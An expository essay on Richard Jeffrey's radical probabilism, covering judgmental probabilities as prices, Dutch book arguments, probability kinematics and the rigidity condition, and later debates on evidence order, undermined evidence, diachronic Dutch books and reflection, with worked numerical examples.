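# Richard Jeffrey's radical probabilism

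## What radical probabilism claims and what it rejects

Radical probabilism is a position in the theory of knowledge that the American philosopher Richard Jeffrey (1926–2002) developed over the second half of the twentieth century. Jeffrey held that a person's degrees of belief can themselves be the foundation of what they think, and that no single rule governs how those degrees should change. He rejected a long tradition that accepts a degree of confidence as reasonable only if it ultimately rests on things the believer is certain of. He still considered himself a Bayesian, meaning someone who treats probability as a degree of belief and uses the mathematics of probability to keep such degrees consistent. The word "radical" separates him from Bayesians who derive their current probabilities from certainties they have acquired.

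Jeffrey sets out most of the view in three texts. *Bayesianism with a Human Face* (1983), a chapter in a volume on the testing of scientific theories, is partly a reply to the philosopher of science Clark Glymour, whose definition of a Bayesian excluded Jeffrey. *Probability and the Art of Judgment* (1992) collects sixteen essays. The introduction was new, and the other fifteen had appeared between 1956 and 1988, though Jeffrey added afterthoughts to many of them. The collection also covers his theory of decision, a large part of his wider work. His last book, *Subjective Probability: The Real Thing* (2004), goes from betting odds to the theory of choice in six chapters and 140 pages, by the count in Fitelson's review (2005). Jeffrey completed it the day before he died, according to the memorial note in Stadler (2004), *Remembering Dick Jeffrey*.

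### Probabilities as prices

Jeffrey's last book begins with the question of whether there was ever life on Mars. Most people can't answer yes or no, but they think intelligent life there is far less likely than some very simple kind. Odds can express the difference. Odds of m:n correspond to a probability of m/(m+n), so if someone's odds are 1:9 for life and 1:999 for intelligent life, the probabilities are 1/10 and 1/1000. This person thinks a bet on life that risks $1 to gain $9 favors neither side. Prices can express the same opinions. The person would consider $1 a fair price for a ticket worth $10 if there was life on Mars and nothing if there wasn't, and one cent a fair price for a similar ticket on intelligent life.

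Jeffrey calls such a number a judgmental probability. Other writers call it a "subjective" or "personal" probability. In the *Preface* to the book, he describes probability as "a mode of judgment." On this view, a person who puts the chance of rain at 70% is reporting a readiness to bet on it at 7:3. Nobody is obliged to have exact probabilities for life or intelligent life on Mars, but a person who has both cannot give life the lower probability, because the existence of intelligent life implies the existence of life.

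A ticket's price measures an opinion only within limits. A Mars ticket is a poor asset, since its holder may die before anyone learns the truth. The size of the stake can also distort the measurement. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), his first published paper, Jeffrey imagined someone who thinks it four times as likely as not that the ice on a lake will bear a skater. An even-money bet on the ice looks good to that person at $1 but, if they have moderate means, bad at $1,000, though their degree of belief is the same. He compared betting odds to a column of mercury, which reliably indicates temperature only between certain limits, beyond which people use other thermometers.

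A person's probabilities at a given time are coherent if they obey the laws of probability. The central law is additivity. If a hypothesis can be true in several incompatible ways, its probability is the sum of the probabilities of those ways. Jeffrey argues for additivity using an election in which exactly three of the candidates, A, B and C, are sages. Let H be the hypothesis that a sage will win. There are four tickets. One pays $1 if H is true, and the other three pay $1 if A, B or C wins, respectively.

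Now suppose a bettor prices the tickets on A, B and C at 20, 15 and 10 cents and the ticket on H at 60, and will buy or sell any of them at those prices. A trader sells the bettor the H ticket for 60 cents and buys the other three from the bettor for 45. If no sage wins, all four tickets are worthless. If a sage wins, the bettor collects $1 on H and owes $1 on exactly one of the others. Either way, the bettor loses 15 cents. If the price of H had been 30 cents, the trader would have reversed the trades and made the same 15 cents. Only a price of 45 cents for H prevents a sure loss. A Dutch book is a set of bets like this one, fair by the bettor's own prices but certain to lose the bettor money.

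Jeffrey takes this argument to show an inconsistency in how the bettor values things. The H ticket and the bundle of three are the same contract, since they are worth the same amount in every possible outcome, but the bettor values it at 60 cents under one description and 45 under another. This is a fault whether or not anyone exploits it, and talk of being fleeced is "just a way of dramatizing the inconsistency". The argument would be weak as advice about sharp operators, because the bettor could decline to bet or live somewhere without bookmakers. Jeffrey credits his reading of the argument to the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, as Brian Skyrms interpreted him.

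Someone might resist the argument's premise that a person who would pay 20, 15 and 10 cents for three tickets separately would pay 45 cents for all of them. This is a claim about how values combine, which logic alone does not supply. It is hard to see why anyone would deny it for sums this small, but the premise matters because coherence is nearly the only thing Jeffrey demands of a person's opinions. In *Radical Probabilism Revisited*, Lyle Zynda therefore argues that, of Jeffrey's theses, the idea that coherence is a kind of consistency most needs examination.

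### Conditioning and the certainties beneath it

Tickets can be conditional too. Consider one that pays $1 if D and H are both true, pays nothing if D is true and H false, and refunds its price if D is false. The price a person thinks right for it is that person's conditional probability for H given D, written pr(H | D). In every case this ticket is worth the same as a pair of simpler ones: a ticket paying $1 if D and H are both true, and a ticket paying the refund, pr(H | D), if D is false. Equal worth requires equal price, so

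pr(H | D) = pr(H and D) + pr(H | D) × (1 − pr(D)),

which rearranges to pr(H and D) = pr(H | D) × pr(D), the product rule.

All of these prices belong to a single moment. Conditioning is a rule for changing probabilities from one moment to the next. Under this rule, someone who becomes certain of D adopts the old probability of H given D as the new probability of H. Suppose a ball comes from one of two urns, with odds of 2:1 in favour of urn 2, and that three quarters of the balls in urn 1 and half of those in urn 2 are black. The probability of black is then 7/12. Someone who sees that the ball is black and conditions on it lowers the probability of urn 2 from 2/3 to 4/7. Coherence requires the probability of urn 2 given black to be 4/7 before the person sees the ball, but the product rule does not establish that the person should adopt 4/7 as the new probability afterwards.

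Conditioning requires a proposition D of which the person has become certain. Many philosophers thought this requirement was correct. C. I. Lewis, the Harvard epistemologist, wrote in 1946, "If anything is to be probable, then something must be certain." He argued that a hypothesis is probable in relation to data, and that if the data are only probable, they must be so in relation to other data. Lewis thought this regress had to end in something given with certainty, which he located in immediate sense experience.

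Rudolf Carnap, who taught Jeffrey at Chicago, developed the idea into a programme. He divided a reasonable person's opinion into a rational part and an empirical part. The rational part is a prior probability function, suited to someone who has had no experience at all. The empirical part is the conjunction of all the data the person has acquired since. The present probability of H is its prior probability conditional on that conjunction. Jeffrey worked within this framework for years, and he and Carnap edited a volume of studies in inductive logic together. Jeffrey eventually gave up trying to analyse judgment into rational and empirical components, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *Guide to the Richard C. Jeffrey Papers, 1934-2002*.

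The senses, Jeffrey wrote in 1983, "are not telegraph lines" along which the world sends sentences for people to condition on. Often people can't formulate a sentence that captures what experience has just taught them and that they are prepared to treat as certain. Collecting everything that has newly acquired probability one doesn't solve the problem, because the collection leaves out too much of what changed the person's mind. Jeffrey's alternative, probability kinematics, is a way to update other beliefs after a change in confidence that stops short of certainty. Bogen (2013), in *Notes to Theory and Observation in Science*, holds that this showed how to do what Lewis had thought impossible. That seems right to the extent that Lewis was denying that uncertain evidence could be of any use. A follower of Lewis can still ask what entitles a person to the uncertain probability used in the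 update. The two sides disagree on this point, because Jeffrey thinks a judgment may be good without anything more basic to certify it.

Jeffrey also rejects Carnap's idea of a privileged starting point. In his last book, he considers two tosses of an ordinary coin. The probability of two heads is 1/3 if we treat 2, 1 and 0 heads as equally probable, but 1/4 if we treat HH, HT, TH and TT as equally probable. The finer division makes more sense here, but a division yields probabilities only when somebody judges its cases equally probable, and a finer division is always possible. For example, we could distinguish heads that land facing north from those that don't. Statistics do not remove the need for judgment either. Adapting a puzzle of Nelson Goodman's, Jeffrey defines a "goy" as a girl born before the twenty-second century or a boy born after it begins. About 49% of births so far have been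 girls, so 49% have been goys. If we take probabilities directly from these frequencies, the first child born in the twenty-second century has a 49% probability of being a girl and a 49% probability of being a goy, which by then means a boy. The two probabilities should add up to 100%. Everyone knows to reject the figure for goys, but the birth records don't provide a reason to do so.

Radical probabilism accepts conditioning only when one has come to believe a proposition D fully and the probability of every other proposition given D has not changed. Probability kinematics also depends on a condition, and Jeffrey says of the two rules that "neither is always right". Richard Bradley's *Radical Probabilism and Bayesian Conditioning* describes the position as antifoundationalist because it has no ideal, unbiased starting point and allows justified changes of belief that do not begin from a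 new certainty.

### Which rule makes a Bayesian

In *Theory and Evidence* (1980), Glymour defines Bayesians as people who update by conditioning and have a definite probability for every sentence of a rich language. Jeffrey rejected both requirements, so he was not a Bayesian by this definition, but he kept the name. He pointed out that "Bayes's rule" has more than one respectable meaning. Glymour meant conditioning. Decision theorists mean choosing the act with the greatest expected utility, which is the average of the values of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A third meaning is a rule about priors, which is to begin from a function Carnap called m*. This function makes every possible number of successes in a run of trials equally probable, so it gives 1/3 for two heads in two tosses. Thomas Bayes, the eighteenth-century clergyman, was a Bayesian in all three senses,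 while Jeffrey claims the title only because he accepts the decision rule.

To apply that rule, the skater needs only present probabilities and preferences. If the probability that the ice will hold is 0.8, and an afternoon's skating is as good as a soaking is bad, then trying the ice has an expected utility of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, against 0 for staying on the bank, so the skater should go. The rule doesn't specify where the 0.8 came from or what the skater should think on hearing a crack. One can therefore accept it without accepting conditioning as a law for all changes of mind, which is all Jeffrey needs against Glymour's definition.

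Jeffrey denies that any coherent set of opinions will do, even though radical probabilism imposes so few rules. He compares opinions to clothes. No law stops people from wearing chain mail on city buses, but they rarely do, because they dress in ways that strike them as suitable. They form opinions in much the same way, mostly because they would find it unthinkable to judge otherwise. The comparison is a good answer to anyone who expects subjectivism to produce many wild opinions, but a weaker answer to a critic who asks what would be wrong with the rare person who held one. Zynda takes up this critic's complaint, that one cannot call probabilities subjective and also call some of them better than others, and argues that Jeffrey's position can meet it.

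### From accepted hypotheses to degrees of judgment

In his *Curriculum Vitae* Jeffrey traces the view to a teenage enthusiasm for logical positivism, which led him to Carnap and then to Princeton for a doctorate with Carl Hempel. The 1956 paper, written at Hempel's suggestion, addressed Richard Rudner's argument that scientists must make value judgments. Rudner reasoned that scientists accept hypotheses, that evidence never completely settles a hypothesis, and that how much evidence is enough depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. For example, we would want more evidence before accepting that a batch of polio vaccine is free of defects than before accepting the same of ball bearings for roller skates.

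Jeffrey accepted the reasoning but used it to reject its first premise. Suppose the hypothesis is that a batch of vaccine is free of active virus. A doctor may want the vaccine for children and a vet may want it for pet monkeys, and the same evidence might be enough for the monkeys but too little for the children. No single decision to accept or reject the hypothesis would then suit both the doctor and the vet. Always using the strictest standard would lead to the wrong choice in every less demanding case. Jeffrey concluded that the scientist should tell both of them how probable the hypothesis is and let each decide. The difficulty is worse for a supposed law of nature, which bears on countless decisions.

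Jeffrey acknowledged difficulties with his view. One was that electrodynamics textbooks list Maxwell's equations without any degree of confirmation. Rudner had also already argued that to announce that the probability is p is just to accept the hypothesis that it is p. Jeffrey replied that scientists have no more business accepting that hypothesis than any other, but he granted that the objection was among the weightiest he faced. Philosophers of science still argue over the exchange, and Henschen, in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, contends that Rudner's recent defenders have failed to refute Jeffrey.

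In 1956, though, Jeffrey was still looking to a theory of how far given evidence confirms a hypothesis. He no longer required the conclusions of inquiry to be certain, but he still treated its premises as certain. *The Logic of Decision* (1965) argued against always updating by conditioning, and *Probable Knowledge* (1968) drew out the consequences for epistemology. Philosophers had puzzled over how knowledge could be merely probable. Jeffrey proposed to deny that knowledge has the importance they attach to it, and to give belief that role instead. This also gives him a better reply to Rudner than he had in 1956. If a probability is a degree of confidence, someone can have it without accepting a further hypothesis about what it is, just as someone can think a dollar is the right price for a ticket without first accepting a theory of that price.

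By 1991, when Jeffrey wrote the *Introduction* (1992) to his collected essays, his target had grown to include Descartes, who treated belief as an act of will, in which one affirms or withholds assent, and hoped to avoid error by affirming only what he had no occasion to doubt. Jeffrey says he doesn't know what "accepting" a sentence as true amounts to, and he suspects that nobody else does either. He thinks people have mistaken their familiarity with accepting gifts, advice and apologies for an understanding of the philosophers' phrase. He replaces Descartes's two options, affirmation and denial, with the whole range of judgmental probabilities from 0 to 1, which still includes the endpoints for anyone who wants to use them.

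## Updating when the evidence is uncertain

In 1983, Jeffrey used an example from Diaconis and Zabell's *Updating Subjective Probability* (1982) to show why conditioning can't be the general rule for learning from experience. A listener is about to play a recording of Shakespeare. She knows that the reader is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud and thinks the two about equally likely. After hearing a few lines, she gives a probability of about 0.9 to the voice being Gielgud's.

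Something definite in the voice changed the listener's mind, but few listeners could describe it in a sentence that they now fully believe. Most wouldn't recognise such a sentence, which would be immensely long, if somebody else wrote it out. Jeffrey sees nothing irrational in this, and he thinks such a listener still has a good reason to be fairly sure. People recognise their friends' faces and handwriting in the same way, and they don't have a sentence to condition on in any of these cases.

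### Rigidity and the formula

Hearing the voice also affects the listener's other opinions. Jeffrey considers the hypothesis that the reader, whoever he is, loved the actress Vivien Leigh. The listener thinks this likely if the reader is Olivier, who married her, and unlikely if he is Gielgud. Jeffrey gives no figures, so let the two probabilities be 0.9 and 0.1. The probability that the reader loved Leigh is then 0.5 before the record starts.

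To find the new probability, take a partition, a list of propositions D1, D2 and so on of which exactly one is true. Here the list has two members, Olivier and Gielgud. Any coherent set of new probabilities obeys the law of total probability:

new(H) = Σ new(H | Di) × new(Di),

where Σ means adding up the terms for every member of the partition. Now suppose that the experience changed the listener's probabilities for the Di without changing the probability of H given any of them. This condition is rigidity: new(H | Di) = old(H | Di) for each i. Substituting the old conditional probabilities for the new ones gives the formula of probability kinematics:

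new(H) = Σ old(H | Di) × new(Di).

For the listener, this gives 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. If one of the Di reaches probability 1, the others fall to 0 and the formula reduces to conditioning, new(H) = old(H | Di). Diaconis and Zabell found that W. F. Donkin, an Oxford astronomer, had partly anticipated the rule in an 1851 paper.

Rigidity is a judgment about the particular case. It seems right here, since the sound of the voice has no bearing on whether Gielgud loved Leigh. It would fail if the reader broke off mid-speech to say how much he missed her. Jeffrey claims only that the formula is correct when rigidity holds and that nothing justifies it when rigidity fails. If a person accepts rigidity but rejects the formula, their new probabilities are incoherent with one another, so the argument for the formula needs no principle beyond coherence.

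Rigidity can always be satisfied formally by using the finest possible partition, whose members settle every question under discussion. Each member either implies H or rules it out, so the probability of H given that member is 1 or 0 both before and after the experience, whatever the experience was. But the formula then requires a new probability for every complete possibility, and anyone who could supply all of those would already have the new probability of H. In Jeffrey's words, using this partition is "simply to start over from scratch". The formula saves work only on a coarser partition, such as the one with two readers.

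There is always a coarsest partition that works, and Diaconis and Zabell show how to find it by grouping together the possibilities whose probabilities changed in the same ratio. In the recording case, every possibility in which Olivier is the reader becomes a fifth as probable as before, and every possibility in which Gielgud is the reader becomes 1.8 times as probable, so the method divides the possibilities by reader. Because the method needs the new probabilities as inputs, it can only describe a change of mind after it has happened.

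### Learning from someone else's observation

Jeffrey's 2004 book puts the formula to work in a hospital. A pathologist examines a tissue sample and arrives at probabilities of 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2 for three diagnoses, A, B and C. The patient's chances of survival given these diagnoses are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, and nothing on the slide alters them. The probability of survival is therefore

1/3 × 0.4 + 1/6 × 0.6 + 1/2 × 0.9 = 41/60,

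or about 0.68.

A clinician who knows the patient might trust the pathologist's reading of the slide but not her prior probabilities. Her final probabilities combine the two, and the clinician wants only the reading. If the pathologist initially considered the three diagnoses equally probable, the slide left the probability of A unchanged, halved that of B and multiplied that of C by 3/2. She can then report just the factors 1, 1/2 and 3/2. Each is also a Bayes factor, the new odds of a diagnosis relative to A divided by the old odds.

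Suppose the clinician's own probabilities for the three diagnoses were 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Multiplying them by the pathologist's factors gives 1/4, 1/4 and 3/8. These add up to 7/8, so the clinician divides each by 7/8 and gets 2/7, 2/7 and 3/7. The book gives the clinician's old probability of survival as 3/8, which follows if the probabilities of survival given the three diagnoses are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2. With the new probabilities for the diagnoses, the probability of survival rises to 3/7, which the book mistakenly prints as 1/2.

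The distinction between a final probability and a factor has practical consequences. *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (Jacobs 2018) considers a disease that affects 1% of people and a test that is positive for 90% of the sick and 5% of the healthy. Someone reads the result in the dark and is 80% sure it is positive. Jeffrey's formula, with 0.8 as the new probability of a positive result, gives a 12% probability of disease. A method from the computer scientist Judea Pearl gives 3%.

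Jacobs treats these as two ways of updating and says it often remains unclear when to use which. Much of the difference comes from what "80% sure" means. In Pearl's method, it measures the strength of the evidence and multiplies the odds of a positive result by 4, which raises the probability of that result from about 6% to about 20%. If 20% is used as the new probability of a positive result, Jeffrey's formula gives the same 3% as Pearl's method. Anyone who reports an uncertain observation should therefore say whether the number already includes their prior opinion.

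### Does the order of the evidence matter?

The order in which people learn things doesn't affect their final probabilities when they update by conditioning, but it can when they update by probability kinematics. Suppose two friends hear the recording, and one puts the probability that it is Gielgud at 0.9 and the other at 0.6. A person who adopts each friend's probability in turn will end up at 0.6 or 0.9, depending on which friend spoke last, because the later opinion replaces the earlier one.

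Bayes factors avoid this. If both friends began at even odds, their factors in favour of Gielgud are 9 and 3/2. Someone who also begins at even odds and multiplies by both factors ends up with odds of 27:2, a probability of about 0.93, in either order. Multiplying the factors is sensible only if the second friend's report adds evidence to the first. If both friends noticed the same trick of pronunciation, multiplying their factors counts it twice, whichever comes first.

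Adopting new probabilities on one partition and then on another sometimes gives the same result in either order. Diaconis and Zabell imagine a theft with four equally likely suspects: a left-handed woman, a left-handed man, a right-handed woman and a right-handed man. One piece of evidence puts the probability that the thief is left-handed at 0.8, and another puts the probability that the thief is a woman at 0.7. Whichever update comes first, the probability that the thief is the left-handed woman ends up at 0.56. Diaconis and Zabell proved that the order makes no difference exactly when updating on either partition would leave the probabilities on the other unchanged. That condition holds here because handedness and sex are independent among the suspects.

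Some philosophers thought the cases where order matters counted against Jeffrey. Frank Döring argued in 1999 that a psychology based on the rule was incomplete because of its sensitivity to order. Marc Lange replied that two sequences that use the same numbers in opposite orders are not the same experiences in opposite orders. Raising the probability for Gielgud from 0.5 to 0.6 takes a little evidence in his favour, but lowering it from 0.9 to 0.6 takes evidence against him. This reply seems to me to refute the charge that the rule is inconsistent, although it leaves open how to describe what an experience contributes.

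Wagner, in *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability*, traces this further question to letters that Carnap wrote to Jeffrey in the late 1950s. Carnap pointed out that a person's new probabilities depend on all their evidence, old and new. Hartry Field developed this point in 1978 by rewriting Jeffrey's formula so that its inputs were, in effect, averages of Bayes factors. With those inputs, updates on different partitions give the same result in either order. But Field took each input to measure the direct effect of a sensory stimulus, and in 1980 Daniel Garber showed that this causes a problem. If a glance at a cloth in poor light slightly favours blue, on Field's account enough identical glances will make a person practically certain that it is blue, although they learn nothing from the later glances.

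Wagner thinks philosophers neglected Field's mathematics because they drew the wrong conclusion from Garber's example. The mathematics doesn't require equal stimuli to have equal effects. A factor can represent what a person learns from a glance, and if they learn nothing, the factor is 1. This answers Garber, but it gives up Field's hope of determining the input from the stimulus, because the person still has to judge how much they have learned.

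Jeffrey made a mistake about order in a 1988 paper. He proposed using the ratio of new to old probability for each member of a partition, instead of the ratio of new to old odds. A ratio of 2 makes sense for someone whose old probability is 0.3, but it would raise an old probability of 0.6 to 1.2, which is more than 1. In one of his worked examples, Wagner found an intermediate step where the probabilities added up to 441/437. When Jeffrey learned of the problem, he proposed dividing by the total, as the clinician does with 7/8, but he never discussed it in print. The division preserves the ratios between the factors, which are all that matters.

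Ratios of new to old odds are also useful when a group combines its members' opinions. The members might update their opinions and then combine them, or combine them and then update the result. Wagner (2010) showed that the methods of combination for which both orders give the same result are those that commute with Jeffrey's rule when its inputs are these ratios.

### Evidence that later goes bad

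In 2009 Jonathan Weisberg raised a more serious objection, about evidence that a person later has reason to distrust. Suppose a ball looks red to an observer, whose probability that it is red rises from 0.5 to 0.85. The observer then learns that the room's lamp is red, so any ball would have looked red. The probability should fall back to about 0.5.

Weisberg argued that updating by Jeffrey's rule prevents this. Before the observer looks, the colour of the lamp has no bearing on the colour of the ball, so the probability of a red lamp is the same, say 0.1, whether or not the ball is red. If the observer updates on the partition of red and not red, rigidity keeps both conditional probabilities at 0.1. The lamp is therefore still irrelevant to the colour of the ball afterwards, and discovering that the lamp is red leaves the probability that the ball is red at 0.85. Ordinary conditioning on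 the proposition that the ball is red would be no better.

Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, replied that rigidity plainly fails on this partition, and that a suitable partition allows the later correction. A partition that includes the lamp shows how this can work:

| Possibility | Before looking | After looking |
|---|---|---|
| Red ball, white lamp | 0.45 | 0.80 |
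| Red ball, red lamp | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Other ball, white lamp | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Other ball, red lamp | 0.05 | 0.05 |

After the look, the probability that the ball is red is 0.85, but given a red lamp it is still 0.5. Rigidity fails on the smaller partition because the probability of a red lamp given a red ball has dropped from 0.10 to about 0.06. Rigidity can still hold on the larger partition for other questions, such as whether the ball belongs to a child who likes red.

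This reply requires the observer to consider in advance the lamp, tinted glasses, poor eyesight and anything else that might undermine the observation. The formula also doesn't determine the numbers in the last column. Gallow therefore accepts Weisberg's argument and proposes a new rule for evidence whose meaning depends on background theories, with conditioning as a special case. Huber (2014), in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, denies that there is a problem to solve. Weisberg's argument does show that the most natural partition is often the wrong one. But it is a weaker objection to Jeffrey than to someone who thinks the rule applies everywhere, since Jeffrey always made it conditional on rigidity. *Radical Probabilism and Bayesian Conditioning* takes a similar view of such failures, treating conditioning methods as tools of judgment rather than valid rules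 of inference.

Rigidity also provides a test for extensions of the rule. Wagner (2013), in *Generalizing Jeffrey Conditionalization*, covers evidence that bears on overlapping groups. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carl are equally likely to have written an anonymous note. After glimpsing it, you give probability 0.6 to its being in French and 0.4 to its being in German. Ann writes only French, Carl writes only German, and Bob writes both. Wagner's rule divides the 0.6 equally between Ann and Bob and the 0.4 equally between Bob and Carl, which gives Ann 0.3, Bob 0.5 and Carl 0.2. This is right only if learning the language would rule somebody out without changing the odds between the other two. If Bob chose his language by tossing a coin, a French note would be more likely to be Ann's than Bob's. Wagner insists that any generalisation needs a condition of this kind, and he criticises several rival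 rules that reproduce Jeffrey's formula without one.

In *Paraconsistent and paracomplete probabilities*, Borja Macías, Coniglio and Hernández-Tello (2026) extend Jeffrey's update to probabilities over a logic in which there can be evidence both for and against a sentence, or no evidence either way, and in which information can be marked as reliable. They define the update in two ways, one through the logic's models and one through its formulas, and prove that the two agree. Someone whose sources contradict each other can therefore use Jeffrey's update, but must still decide which of their conditional opinions the new information has left unchanged.

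### Is there a certainty underneath?

A defender of conditioning can still suspect that the listener became certain of something but can't say what. Mathematically, we can nearly always add a proposition that would produce the same change if the listener became certain of it. For example, suppose there are 18 tickets, nine marked "Gielgud" and nine marked "Olivier", with a star on every Gielgud ticket and on one Olivier ticket. A ticket drawn at random is a Gielgud ticket with probability 1/2, but given a star the probability is 9/10. The listener's change of mind therefore looks just like conditioning on a star.

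Diaconis and Zabell proved more generally that one can represent a change of mind as conditioning in some larger set of possibilities exactly when there is a fixed number B such that no possibility's new probability is more than B times its old one. For the listener, B can be 1.8. With finitely many possibilities, the condition always holds unless something that had probability 0 now has a positive probability. It can fail when there are infinitely many. For example, no one can get from a Poisson distribution to a geometric one by conditioning, because the Poisson probabilities of large numbers shrink so much faster than the geometric ones that no B is big enough.

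The theorem doesn't show that the listener actually conditioned on anything. The star is chosen only because it gives the right answer, and it doesn't stand for any feature of the voice. Diaconis and Zabell say that demanding a list of vocal features would be "a logician's parody of a complex psychological process".

They make the same point with evidence that is easy to state. A surgical team is about to try a new operation three times, and a colleague reports that another hospital had 80 successes in 100 attempts. The team had probabilities for the eight possible sequences of success and failure, but none for this report. To condition on it, they would have to judge how probable the report was before they heard it, which people find extremely hard. This would also save no work, because the probability they would need for each hypothesis amounts to the new one they are looking for. If the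 team thinks the report gives no information about the order of successes, Jeffrey's rule is simpler. They need new probabilities only for 0, 1, 2 and 3 successes, and can use the formula to calculate the new probability of each sequence.

Conditioning on something learned for certain can still give the wrong answer. In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern (2014) discuss an old puzzle in which two of three prisoners, a, b and c, will be executed. Prisoner a asks the jailer to name one of the others who will die, and the jailer names b. If a conditions on the fact that b will die, his own probability of execution drops from 2/3 to 1/2. But the jailer had to name b if c was to be spared, and could have named either b or c if a was. If the jailer would have tossed a coin in that case, a's probability of execution is still 2/3. Prisoner a is certain that b will die, but the way he learned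 it has changed the odds between the remaining possibilities, so rigidity fails. He can get the right answer by conditioning on what the jailer said, if he has probabilities for what the jailer would say in each case. Grünwald and Halpern note that people often can't list the possible messages until they have received one.

Brian Skyrms suggested that the hidden certainty could be about the listener's own new probabilities. Let R be the proposition that the listener's new probability for Gielgud is 0.9. Suppose that the old probability of Gielgud given R was 0.9, and that once we know who the reader is, R has no further bearing on whether he loved Leigh. Conditioning on R then gives 0.18, the same answer as Jeffrey's formula. The mathematics works if the listener already had opinions about what they would come to think. But it is less useful for justifying the move to 0.9, since R is true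 only because the listener has already made that move, and so can't be their reason for making it.

Jeffrey returned to the matter in "Softcore Empiricism", a section of his last book, with the example of a shirt that is either blue or green. A glance can change a person's odds between the two colours without giving them any sentence to be certain of. C. I. Lewis would have looked for such a sentence in how the shirt appeared. The person could always say that it looked like *that*, but to condition on this they would need an earlier probability that the shirt was blue given that it looked like that, and they had none. Jeffrey grants that there is definite evidence and that it justifies the change of mind. An imaginary observer with a prior probability for every possible pattern of light could condition on the pattern that arrived. A person with ordinary eyesight has only the new odds and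 has to judge whether they are any good.

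## Changes of mind that follow no fixed rule

When a glance changes a person's odds on some propositions, they still have to work out how to revise their other probabilities. According to Jeffrey, every formula for doing so depends on rigidity, the condition that probabilities conditional on those propositions stay the same, and no further formula can determine whether rigidity holds.

*Probability*, a draft textbook chapter by Jeffrey, proves that becoming certain of something is not enough to justify conditioning on it. Suppose someone draws a card from a normal deck and sees that it is an ace. They are certain that it is an ace, and equally certain that it is an ace or a deuce. Conditioning on "ace" gives an ace probability 1, while conditioning on "ace or deuce" gives it 1/2. Rigidity fails for "ace or deuce" because seeing the card changed the probability of an ace given that proposition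 from 1/2 to 1.

Conditioning on the most specific thing you have learned doesn't always give the right probability, as Jeffrey's jelly bean example shows. Half the green beans in a bag are lime and half are mint. You pull out a bean and see that it is green, but you also see its shade, and you know that mint is twice as common as lime among beans of that shade. Your probability for mint should now be 2/3, although your earlier probability for mint given green was 1/2. You could condition on the shade if you had a name for it and an earlier opinion about it. If a reliable informant had telegraphed only the word "green", you could safely condition on green.

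The Monty Hall problem is the puzzle of the three prisoners in another form. A contestant chooses door 1 of three, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3, reveals no car, and offers a switch to door 2. Conditioning only on the car not being behind door 3 gives the other doors 1/2 each. But the host, like the jailer, had a choice only if the car is behind door 1. Let q be the probability that he would open door 3 in that case. The odds of door 1 against door 2 were 1:1 and are now q:1, so the probability of door 1 is q/(1 + q). If the host tosses a coin to choose, this is 1/3, and switching wins two times out of three. It is 1/2 only if q = 1, meaning that he opens door 3 whenever he can. A contestant who conditions only on the car not being behind door 3 is therefore assuming, perhaps without noticing, that he does so.

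Some writers looked for a deeper principle in the idea that a change of mind should be as small as the evidence allows. On several mathematical measures of distance, probability kinematics gives the closest new probabilities that satisfy rigidity and have the required values on the partition. Jeffrey thought this showed that the measures were good. It didn't justify the formula, because coherence already guarantees the formula when rigidity holds. He valued such principles for the suggestions they offer when no useful partition is rigid. In *Decision*, another draft chapter, he compares rigidity to an engineer's assumption that rods don't bend, which holds within rough bounds, like the load limits for bridges.

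### David Lewis's argument for conditioning

The philosopher David Lewis devised an argument that seems to give conditioning more authority than this. Paul Teller published it in 1973, crediting Lewis. Suppose a bettor will learn tomorrow whether D is true. Her probability for D is 0.5 and her probability for H given D is 0.6, but she plans to adopt 0.5 for H if she learns that D is true. A trader who knows her plan trades with her as follows.

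1. Today he sells her, for 60 cents, a conditional ticket that pays $1 if D and H are both true and refunds its price if D is false.
2. He also sells her, for 5 cents, a ticket that pays 10 cents if D is true.
3. If D turns out true, he buys the conditional ticket back for 50 cents, which by then is her price for it.

| | D true | D false |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional ticket | −10 cents | 0 |
| Side ticket on D | +5 cents | −5 cents |
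| Total | −5 cents | −5 cents |

She loses 5 cents either way. If she had planned to adopt 0.7 for H, the trader would have bought the conditional ticket from her for 60 cents and, if D turned out true, sold it back to her for 70. With the same side ticket as before, she would again lose 5 cents either way. Only a plan to adopt 0.6, her present probability for H given D, protects her.

Jeffrey replied that the argument assumes the agent knows today what her probabilities will be tomorrow if she learns D. Without that, the trader can't tell whether to buy or sell the conditional ticket. Colin Howson similarly argues in *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* that someone who picks new probabilities after learning D is not open to a Dutch book, however they pick them. Only someone who follows a rule fixed in advance risks the loss. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) also limits Lewis's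 proof to "certain natural learning scenarios".

Lewis's argument is a good one about plans, but most changes of mind don't carry out a plan. A defender of conditioning might answer that a rational person ought to have one. It is reasonable to expect a plan from a doctor waiting for a test that can only come back positive or negative, and Lewis's argument shows that the doctor should plan to condition. It is much less reasonable to expect one from the person with the jelly bean, who would need a plan for every shade of green.

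### Today's opinion of tomorrow's opinion

Jeffrey and his wife once noticed a slight, distinguished man with a moustache on Broadway, with police and cameramen around him. They smiled tentatively, he came over and shook hands, and someone gave them badges. By the end they had no doubt that he was David Dinkins, the mayor of New York. They had no plan for this, and Jeffrey says they had no hope of formulating the sensory data that had convinced them. Coherence required their opinions to fit together at each moment, but it didn't limit how those opinions could change from one moment to the next.

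The statistician Michael Goldstein in 1983 and the philosopher Bas van Fraassen in 1984 proposed a limit that doesn't depend on how people learn. Van Fraassen called it reflection. If new(H) is the probability that a person will have for H tomorrow, then today

pr(H | new(H) = r) = r.

Multiplying each possible r by its probability and adding the results gives the form that Goldstein used, in which today's probability equals today's expectation of tomorrow's. Suppose a person's probability for H is 0.5, and she thinks it has a 1/3 chance of moving to 0.9 tomorrow and a 2/3 chance of moving to 0.3. Her expectation is 1/3 × 0.9 + 2/3 × 0.3 = 0.5, as reflection requires. If she thought the two moves equally likely, her expectation would be 0.6, and she would have no good reason to wait until tomorrow to become more confident.

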